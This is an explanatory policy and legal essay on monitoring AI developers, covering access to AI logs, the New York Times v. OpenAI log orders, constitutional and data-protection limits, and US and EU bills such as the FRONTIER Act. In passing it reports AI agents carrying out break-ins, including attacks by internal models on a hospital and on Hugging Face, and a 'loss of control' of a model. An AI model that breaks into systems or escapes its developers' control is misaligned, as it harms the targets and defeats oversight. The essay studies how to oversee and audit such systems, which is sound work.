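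Neither method would help if Alder's software had recorded the wrong account at 02:10, because the hash and the escrowed copy would both match the false entry. The hospital would then need a record from someone else. If the account in the log belonged to a customer, the tokens the agent used should appear on that customer's bill for March, and the customer would have its own copy.

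## Who could see the records and what the law forbids

The hospital needs only one field from Alder's log for 3 March, the one that identifies the account that started the agent. Alder could show the hospital just that field, or hand over the log for the whole hour, including the conversations of customers who had nothing to do with the break-in. Somebody has to decide how much each party may read. In the United States the Constitution limits what the government can demand, and in Europe data-protection law also limits what Alder may keep.

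### Five routes to the records

This table starts with the route open to the most people and ends with the one open to the fewest:

| Route | What the reader sees | Who approves it | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Totals, such as GPU-hours for each use | Alder, or a law that sets the contents | The published document |
| Auditor's inspection | Samples of logs and internal documents | Alder, by contract | The auditor's working papers and Alder's access log |
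| Regulator's request | The records that the request names | An official with legal authority | The written request and Alder's reply |
| Court order | The records that the order describes | A judge | The court file, which a judge may seal |
| Emergency access | Whatever might stop an immediate danger | Usually Alder alone | Possibly just an email |

The hospital would learn nothing from a public summary, because a total of 33.6 million GPU-hours does not show one agent's work on one night. An auditor might find the entry for that work, but auditors normally promise their clients confidentiality, so the auditor could not tell the hospital. A regulator could ask for the entry if a statute gave it that power.

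The hospital's best way to get the relevant records is to sue and ask a judge to order Alder to produce them. Police investigating the break-in would also need legal authority. The Stored Communications Act is the US law on messages and files that companies store for their customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), it requires anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the kind of data.

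The same Act lets a company hand over a customer's messages without an order if it believes in good faith that an emergency has put someone in danger of death or serious injury. The company has to decide quickly, relying on what the requester says. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police. US wiretap law has a safeguard that would suit AI logs. Investigators may start an emergency wiretap without an order but must apply for one within 48 hours, so a judge reviews the decision soon afterwards.

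However people get access to the files, Alder's system could log who opened each one and send hashes of the log to an outside party, so that nobody could later delete an entry undetected. The log would also help show whether access had been useful, which European police forces could not show for phone data.

### Customers, insurers, investors and researchers

Customers can usually see their own requests and bills, and people in the EU can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Neither covers Alder's other work. A large business customer can bargain for more, such as the auditor's full report under a confidentiality agreement. Cloud companies already share security audits this way.

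An insurer can ask for any record before it sells a policy, and Alder can refuse and go without cover. If Alder answers falsely, it could lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy that covered hacking because the customer had wrongly stated that it protected its accounts with a second login step, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

Investors mostly see what a company publishes. Delaware, where many US companies are registered, also lets a shareholder with a proper purpose inspect some internal records, mainly board papers. From those, a shareholder might learn whether Alder's directors had discussed the compute account, but wouldn't see the logs behind it.

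Researchers have no general right to an AI company's logs. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a possible model. It lets researchers who study certain risks to society apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest online platforms. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data secure. The platform has 15 days to object that releasing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request.

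Among private parties, people who sue have the strongest claim to the records, because a court can order a company to produce them.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles without permission. They want logs of ChatGPT's answers, to show that it reproduces or competes with their work. The two sides have disputed whether OpenAI must keep the logs and whether it must hand them over.

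In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI preserve every log. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI never told her it would do either. On 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that a user or a privacy law required it to delete. For the next four and a half months, OpenAI kept copies of the conversations people deleted, and those people had no say in it.

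OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October, OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) reported that the newspaper still wanted the company to hold a set of user data from April to September.

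The publishers first asked OpenAI to hand over 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang refused and ordered it to provide the whole sample. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and business ("Enterprise") chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill.

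OpenAI had a reasonable point about proportion. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own expert, who had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, contained relevant text. The publishers denied having conceded that the rest were irrelevant. OpenAI also pointed out that the publishers had recently called it too burdensome to produce 82,150 logs generated by one of the parties. But Wang found that conversations without copied text also mattered, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers were replacing the publishers' articles in the market.

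*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) lists three protections the judges relied on. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the logs.

The sample's small size stopped being a protection in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI that month to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing articles and books. That brings the total to 108 million logs, nine-tenths of the number the publishers originally requested. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these lawsuits, quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to remove identifying details from the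 new logs as well.

Removing names does not always hide a person. Someone who asks about a divorce from the only dentist in a named village is still easy to find. If one conversation in 10,000 still identified its author, the first sample would contain 2,000 such conversations and the full 108 million would contain 10,800. Those authors' privacy depends on the protective order and on the publishers' experts following it.

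In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly destroying evidence. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the company deleted billions of logs and asks the judge to tell the jury about the deletions. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the central copyright question, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

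The case matters for monitoring because a log that Alder keeps for safety investigators is also available to anyone with a relevant lawsuit. A retention law could limit this access, as US law does for cockpit voice recordings, which exist to explain air crashes. A party to a lawsuit can obtain one only if a judge listens to it privately and decides that a fair trial requires it.

### When reading records counts as a search

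The publishers are private parties. When the government wants records, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Officials conduct a search when they intrude on something a person reasonably expects to keep private, and in a criminal investigation they normally need a judge's warrant to do so.

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not reasonably expect privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he took the risk that the bank would pass them on. Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning to dialled phone numbers. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave every question people type to Alder's model unprotected.

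The Court drew a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police needed a warrant to obtain seven days of records of where a suspect's phone had been. It reasoned that location records reveal far more about a person's life than cheques do, and that nobody really chooses to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it is on and people can hardly live without one.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police had Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the bank. The government argued that two hours of location data were too little to matter and that users had chosen to turn on the tracking. The Court rejected both arguments, six to three. It also compared the location records to emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

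*Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that this comparison was a side remark and does not bind other courts. In May, before the ruling, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal decision on whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories. State courts disagree about the closest equivalent, searches that identify everyone who typed certain words into Google. Colorado's supreme court required a warrant, but the lawyer William Fallon reports that Pennsylvania's found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records of what they typed.

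Courts will probably treat chat logs like emails, because the logs are at least as revealing. The government's best argument against this is that users share chats more deliberately than their location, since they want the model to read them. Stein similarly noted that ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted" their messages, but he was ruling on a dispute between private parties, so the Fourth Amendment was not at issue.

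### Lu's argument about encrypted data

In *Compute Monitoring*, Lisa Lu considers a harder case, in which the company that stores the data can't read it. Her main example is a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. To judge what a model could do, a cloud company might have to look inside the customer's work. But the large providers let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys themselves, and offer machines whose memory the provider can't read.

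She argues that compelled access without a warrant may violate the Fourth Amendment. A private company can normally search its own systems as it likes, but if the government makes it search, the company may become the government's agent, and the search then counts as the government's. Customers who encrypt their data reasonably expect privacy, much like someone who locks a briefcase. In her view, the third-party doctrine doesn't help the government, because the customer has never let the provider see the contents.

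The first step depends on how a law is worded. Federal appeals courts have allowed internet companies to scan for images of child abuse because the law requires them only to report what they find, and the companies have their own reasons to look. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have passed this test, since it covered only what a provider already knew. A law that required providers to search would be much more vulnerable to challenge. A court might also treat a licensed private verifier as the government's agent if a law forced Alder to admit the verifier and specified what the verifier must read.

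The legal scholar Orin Kerr disputes the second step. He argued in 2001 that encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, and that police who work out what a message means have not searched anything. Others answer that nobody can guess a modern key the way a linguist can learn a language. The recent phone cases also favour Lu here, because the Court paid close attention to how people use a technology.

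The government could also claim that customers consented by accepting the provider's terms. Some courts have accepted this argument, but others doubt that agreeing to long terms that few people read counts as consent. The largest cloud companies' terms promise customers control over their data, so the claim would be weak unless the companies rewrote those terms.

The law on regulated industries, which Lu does not discuss, offers a better reply. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police inspect a car junkyard without a warrant because the state regulated the trade closely and set limits on the inspections. The Court had also upheld a law that made banks keep records of customers' transactions and report large cash payments. AI companies could face similar duties.

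But the exception for warrantless inspections is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had applied the exception to only four industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and struck down a rule that let police read guest registers on demand because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court did not question the duty to keep the registers.

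*Patel* is a useful guide for Alder's own records. A law could require Alder to log its tests and its agents, and let a regulator demand the logs, provided Alder could contest a demand before complying. *Patel* is less useful for customers' conversations, because it concerned the rights of hotels rather than their guests, and since *Chatrie* customers have a stronger claim of their own.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only software has checked. In cases about child abuse images, two have held that they do and two that they do not. The same uncertainty would apply to a monitoring law that relied on AI to flag suspicious logs. If Alder's software flagged a customer's conversation and sent it to the police before any employee had read it, the police might need a warrant to open it.

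### The First Amendment and what escapes both problems

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but courts generally uphold requirements that businesses disclose commercial information if it is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. A requirement to report chip-hours should easily meet this test. A cloud company's judgement that a customer's model could help with cyberattacks is closer to an opinion, so courts might review a requirement to report it much more strictly.

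Lu also argues that the government would compel speech if it made a provider write software to decrypt customers' data. Courts have treated computer code as speech, and a company that promises privacy would have to write code that contradicts the promise. A tool that decrypted every customer's data would also expose much more data than investigators would need to examine a few dangerous models. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the point.

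This argument is weaker than the one about searches. Many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only runs a machine, and a decryption tool looks more like the second kind. In 1999 a court issued one of the best-known rulings for code as speech, but it later withdrew that ruling. Since CALEA, phone companies have had to build wiretap functions into their networks, and no court has struck down that duty as compelled speech.

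The legal risk therefore varies with what the government demands:

| Demand | Is it a search that needs a warrant? | Is it compelled speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, bills and customers' names | Probably not | Probably not |
| Logs of Alder's own tests and agents | Probably not, if Alder can object first | Probably not |
| Customers' conversations that Alder can read | Probably, but unsettled | Probably not |
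| Encrypted data that the provider cannot read | Probably | Possibly, if the provider must write a decryption tool |
| A judgement on what a customer's model could do | Possibly, if the provider must look inside | Quite possibly |

The compute account falls in the first row and the logs of the 2026 break-ins are mostly in the second, so the most useful records are also among the easiest to require. A scheme that gives an outsider only hashes should also be safe, until someone asks for the data behind them. Lu warns that regulators who use only safe measurements may learn less about the dangers.

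### Trade secrets and European data protection

A compute account can reveal a company's plans. If Alder's published training total rose from 2 million to 12 million GPU-hours, rivals would know that a large model was coming. Alder could give a regulator exact figures immediately and publish rounded ones three months later, which would protect most of the secret and still inform the public.

The regulator then holds confidential information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's safety data were its property, and that the government might owe compensation if it revealed data it had promised to keep confidential. The company had no claim to compensation for data it had submitted without that promise. A monitoring law should therefore state from the start which records the government may publish. Logs of experiments need more protection than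 totals because a competitor can use them to copy a training method.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers Alder's European customers even if its data centre is in Texas. Alder may collect personal data only for a stated purpose, and may keep only as much as that purpose requires, for only as long as necessary. The possibility that the data might be useful later is a weak justification for keeping it. A law that required Alder to keep every European customer's conversations would also conflict with the EU court's rulings on phone data.

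A foreign court's order is not enough by itself to justify sending Europeans' data abroad, which probably explains why the October 2025 order in the ChatGPT case exempted European users. Alder would need to mark each record with the customer's region when creating it, so that it could apply different rules later. The GDPR would still apply if Alder replaced names with codes but could link the codes to people.

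Alder can keep hash records and still honor the right to erasure if it adds a long random number to each conversation before hashing it. When a customer asks for deletion, Alder can delete both the conversation and the random number and leave the old hash in the chain, as Sharif's tombstones do. Once the random number is deleted, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about what the customer wrote.

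### Answering a question without handing over the record

A sealed facility like Cankaya's could check the log entry against the hash from March and tell the hospital only whether the account belonged to Alder or to a customer. If the account was Alder's, the hospital would not need to read anybody's conversations.

The answer would prove only that the log contained this entry in March, not that the entry was true or that the log was complete. It would also be no use if the hospital had asked the wrong question. For example, if an Alder employee had used a customer's account, the facility would correctly report that the account belonged to a customer.

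OpenAI offered a similarly narrow answer when it proposed to search the 20 million chats itself. The offer failed partly because the two sides disagreed about what to look for. OpenAI wanted to look for copied articles, while the publishers also wanted to study ordinary answers that might replace a visit to a newspaper's website. The publishers also did not trust OpenAI to run the search. The Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* reports that their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accused OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its data. A narrow answer is much more useful if someone other than the record's owner runs the search.

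Answers to many narrow questions can together reveal the whole record. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one account among a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. A regulator who asked for the total GPU-hours of all customers, and then of all customers but one, could find that customer's use by subtraction. The facility should keep a list of past questions and refuse any new one whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would single someone out, unless a judge approves it.

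Investigators could also open a record in stages. In the Virginia robbery case, Google first gave police location data without names, then more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally three names. But officers chose whom to pursue at the second and third stages without returning to a judge. Two justices thought this made the warrant invalid, and the majority left the question to a lower court. For AI logs, a judge could approve each stage separately, though this would cause some delay.

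### The surveillance objection

A law could require AI companies to keep every conversation for a year so that investigators could look into incidents. An official who became interested in someone in November could then read what that person had asked in February, when nobody suspected them of anything. The logs would reveal people's thoughts as well as their movements, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. The U.S. Supreme Court called similar power over location data "a virtual panopticon", after a prison design in which one guard can watch every inmate. It saw little comfort in a two-hour limit, because officials can choose which two hours to read.

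Investigators also tend to use such powers more often over time. Google received its first warrant to identify phones near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In September 2025 federal investigators obtained a warrant to identify a suspect in a child exploitation case by the questions he had typed into ChatGPT, one of which was about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. Few people would object to that search, but the same method could produce a list of everyone who had asked how to get an abortion or join a protest.

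Surveillance used to be limited because no police force had enough staff to read millions of conversations. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts in its search for break-ins, and a government could use a model to read citizens' chats in the same way. A future government would also inherit the archive, whatever the people who set it up had intended.

The best reply is that monitoring AI companies doesn't require an archive of their customers' conversations. A compute account contains no conversations. A law could also require logs of the companies' own tests and agents, where the 2026 break-ins began, and exclude customers. Technical limits can make that exclusion hard to undo. In July 2025 Google moved its location records from its servers to users' devices, and says it can no longer use those records to answer warrants to identify phones near a crime scene. AI companies also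 already store many chats for their own reasons, so rejecting monitoring would leave most of the danger in place.

This reply works for a narrow law, but the law might not stay narrow. Investigators would want the logs it leaves out when a customer uses a model to commit a serious crime, and the first such crime would bring demands to include them. The US telecoms regulator extended CALEA to internet providers without a new act of Congress. A monitoring law could exclude customers' conversations in the statute itself and give the regulator no power to change that, so any extension would need a public vote in the legislature.

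## Whether monitoring can be required by law

The US Constitution would probably allow a law requiring compute accounts and logs of a company's own tests and agents, but Congress has not passed one. Several recent laws and bills contain related requirements, which differ considerably even though people often call them all monitoring or auditing.

### Four legal duties

In the hospital break-in of 3 March, a duty to create a record would require Alder to write down which account started the agent, even if Alder had no use for the information. A duty to keep the record would forbid Alder from deleting it in May. A duty to allow inspection would require Alder to show it to an official or auditor who asked in June. Under continuous monitoring, an outsider would not need to ask, because they would receive the records as Alder made them or have a device on Alder's cables.

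US stockbrokers have all four duties: they must make certain records, keep them, hand them over on request and report every order to the Consolidated Audit Trail. Sending an outsider hourly hashes of AI compute and traffic records would be a mild form of continuous monitoring, because the outsider could not read the records from the hashes.

The main bill in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Senator Mark Warner takes a different approach in the Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Secure AI Act). The table sorts these and other measures by their main duties and gives their status on 5 December 2026.

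| Law or proposal | Main duties | What they cover | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Create, keep | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | None (voluntary) | A scheme for private verifiers | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | None for AI developers | A register of AI auditors | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | Create | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
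| Illinois SB 315 | Create | Safety frameworks, incident reports | Enacted 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Create, allow inspection | Technical documents, including training compute | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Create, keep, allow inspection | Automatic activity logs | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Create, keep, allow inspection | Safety frameworks, audits, verifiers' reports | Referred to committees 23 July 2026 |
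| Secure AI Act | Allow inspection | The model itself, before release | Introduced 21 July 2026 |
| Data centre disclosure bill (S.5054) | Create | Electricity and water use | Introduced July 2026 |
| Senate AI transparency bill | Create | Disclosures by certain AI companies | Announced 24 September 2026 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation framework | Create | How companies use AI to develop AI | Proposal, October 2026 |
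| Anthropic's draft bill | Allow inspection | Outside evaluation of models | Leaked October 2026, under revision |
| US rule on remote use of AI chips | Keep | Records of licensed chips | In effect since 19 November 2026 |

None of these measures requires continuous monitoring of chips or traffic. Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems make companies create activity logs, keep them and show them to officials.

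### California, New York and Illinois

The three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, the first of the three, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state a summary every three months of the risks from their internal use of models. A company that redacts a published document must keep the redacted passages for five years. The law does not require any of these documents to show how the company used its chips.

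*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on checks, because it gives officials no general right to read a company's logs or enter its data centres. Ziosi and colleagues say that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

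Information might not reach the government because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI could probably have argued that this part of the definition did not apply. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition and shortens the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, but it doesn't define "loss of control".

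New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring much of the text closer to California's. This fits a pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found across the states up to June 2026, in which the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. A duty to publish compute accounts would go well beyond current practice, so this record is discouraging for its supporters.

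California's two newer laws deal with the people who check AI companies. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for verifiers, so AI companies can legally ignore it. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Both laws might make it easier to find a competent auditor, but neither gives auditors access to any more records.

### The EU AI Act

European law comes closer to requiring a compute record. A company that offers a general-purpose model must document the computing used to train it, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. The EU's AI Office can ask to see these documents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches such as giving it false information. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

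Under this duty, Alder would have to report one total for each model, say 3 × 10^25 operations, but not what its other chips were doing at the time. An official could compare the total with the model's size and training data, and might notice if it was far too low, but could not use it to find a second model that Alder never offered to anyone.

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess borrowers. These systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months and give the authorities access on request. The duties were to start in August 2026 for most of these systems. EU legislators have since postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

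These logs would have done little to help investigators of the 2026 break-ins. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, although testing in real-world conditions can fall outside the exemption. A security test is also not a high-risk use just because the agent might misbehave. Even if the duty had applied, keeping the logs for six months would not have been long enough for Anthropic's January break-in.

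### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released earlier in the year. That draft also covered subjects such as AI literacy and workforce development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

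It sorts companies into three tiers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below:

| Tier | Threshold | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration |
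| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of such spending in 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The threshold of 10^26 operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Alder's 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass it in about 29 days if they all worked on one model at 40 per cent of peak speed.

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier. A research company that spent $20 billion on AI but had no customers would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit or verifier. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, although the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

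Whether a company appears to meet the threshold also depends on its own count of operations. If Alder trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but declared 9 × 10^25, it would appear to fall outside the bill. The difference is about six days' work for its chips. An auditor could discover the error, but if this were Alder's only large model, the false figure would prevent the audit.

### Audits, verifiers and penalties

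The yearly audit checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, much as financial auditors do under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The developer must keep the full report for as long as one of its frontier models is in use, plus five years.

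Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO has a harder job than the auditor because it must judge whether the company's safety measures are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The assessment also covers the company's internal use of models. The IVO must report at least every six months, and if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

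The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the IVO as having access to unredacted records "at any time". The bill's wording is narrower. When the IVO asks, the company must give it timely access to whatever is reasonably necessary for the IVO's work. The bill's "ongoing monitoring" is a series of inspections, and nothing in the bill gives the IVO a live feed from Alder's chips.

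Companies can forbid the yearly auditor to copy documents or take notes, and can require it to work on the premises. They can also restrict what IVOs take away, but the restrictions must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access.

Most breaches can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue. Anthropic was spending about $49 million a day on compute, based on figures in its stock market filing, so the maximum daily penalty for one breach would equal about half an hour of that spending. Several breaches at once would cost more, and the government could also ask a court to order compliance.

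The bill requires very large developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for five years, but the list of IVO-related breaches that carry the $1 million penalty leaves out this duty. The list instead includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, even though that subsection requires nothing of developers. This looks like a drafting mistake. The government could still seek a court order, but that would not recover records that had already been deleted.

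### Whether the bill requires compute or traffic records

The FRONTIER Act does not require a company to record how it used its chips or what data crossed its network. It mentions computing power only to set and adjust its thresholds. When a company registers, it must name its large owners and give its office addresses, but it need not disclose how many chips it has. In its report on each new model, it must list the languages the model supports, but need not disclose how much computing went into the model.

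Supporters of the bill could answer that companies already keep detailed compute logs and an IVO could ask for them. An IVO could even include a compute account in the method it submits with its licence application. This is a fair answer for the largest developers as long as the logs exist. But the bill would forbid deleting only files that supported an assessment, so Alder could delete its other scheduling logs after a week. If it did, an IVO that came every six months would find only the last week's logs.

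The Under Secretary might try to require logging of every job by regulation, since the bill provides for minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments. But Trahan's office calls this rulemaking power "narrow", and Alder could argue in court that the logging requirement exceeds it. A sentence in the statute requiring the logs would be much safer.

The gap matters most for the bill's strongest power, which would let the Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally also cover modified versions and new models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Violating the order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison. To check that Alder had obeyed, somebody would have to know what all its chips were doing, which is the problem Lifland raises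 about any halt. The bill does not provide for any record that would reveal a breach.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside verification or incident reports. The sponsors' summary says this clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause would probably also block a state law requiring compute accounts if that law's purpose was to reduce catastrophic risks. Laws that apply to businesses generally would survive, so a state could still require every large data centre to report its electricity use.

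### Other federal proposals

Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to AI models instead of monitoring records. Developers would have to provide the National Security Agency with a covered model, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the agency could offer guidance but could not block the release or require changes. A company that refused access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. The bill would replace a voluntary arrangement that the White House set up in June. Like any check before release, the bill's review would miss internal models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

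S.5054, a less noticed bill in Warner's package, could be more useful for checking compute. It would make data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more report their electricity and water use every year, and the government would publish the figures. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling, 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 of them. Alder's 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 140 megawatts if they all used as much power as an H100. If Alder left 10,000 of them out of its compute account, the building would use about 11 per cent more electricity than the account implied.

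A separate site with 2,000 chips would need only about 3 megawatts, far below the threshold. But the figures would help with the inventory, and the FRONTIER Act provides nothing for that. King & Spalding note that S.5054 would also override confidentiality clauses that prevent the required disclosures. They think neither of Warner's bills is likely to pass in its current form before the session ends.

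In September two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a bill that would require disclosures from certain AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce it (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission already pursues businesses for deceptive claims, so it has experience with false statements but much less with data centres.

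DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Compute records, especially the total compute used for internal inference, would be natural evidence for these disclosures. Without such records, a company could describe its use of AI in general terms that nobody could check.

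Anthropic's draft bill would require less than the House bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording of that provision because it was "not precise enough".

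A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office, and one section dealt with frontier models, chips and cloud computing together. The bill lapsed in January 2025. The current House bill keeps the oversight of models but leaves out chips and cloud companies.

### The rule on remote use of chips

The United States already regulates some computing through export controls. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so they could use the chips without importing them. In response, the government has required a licence since 19 November for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

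To know whether it needs a licence, a data centre operator has to find out who its customers are and how much computing they get. Billing records can show the amount of computing fairly reliably. Identifying the customers is harder, because a Chinese company could rent through a reseller or split its order among several firms that seem unconnected. So the operator has to check who owns and pays for each account.

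These are the checks that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies, applied to one country's customers. US export law also requires companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. But the test depends on the customer and the amount of computing, so an operator can apply it without knowing whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer questions. The rule is good evidence that a government can make data centres check their customers, even abroad, but much weaker evidence that it could make them account for each job.

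### What a monitoring law would still need

A monitoring law would first have to say who it covers. A threshold based on the model is awkward because a regulator must know about the model before it knows whom to monitor. Warner's definition has the same problem because it covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. A threshold based on the chips a company controls, whether owned or rented, would be easier to check from outside, through sales records and electricity bills. It would also cover the research company with no revenue. But it would include some climate modelers and film studios too, so the law would need a short form for operators that do no AI work.

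Deciding what counts as AI work is difficult even for tax purposes. Under S.5054, a building counts as an AI data centre if at least 20 per cent of it is used for AI. King & Spalding point out that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate the percentage, which could differ depending on whether it is measured by floor space, electricity or chip-hours.

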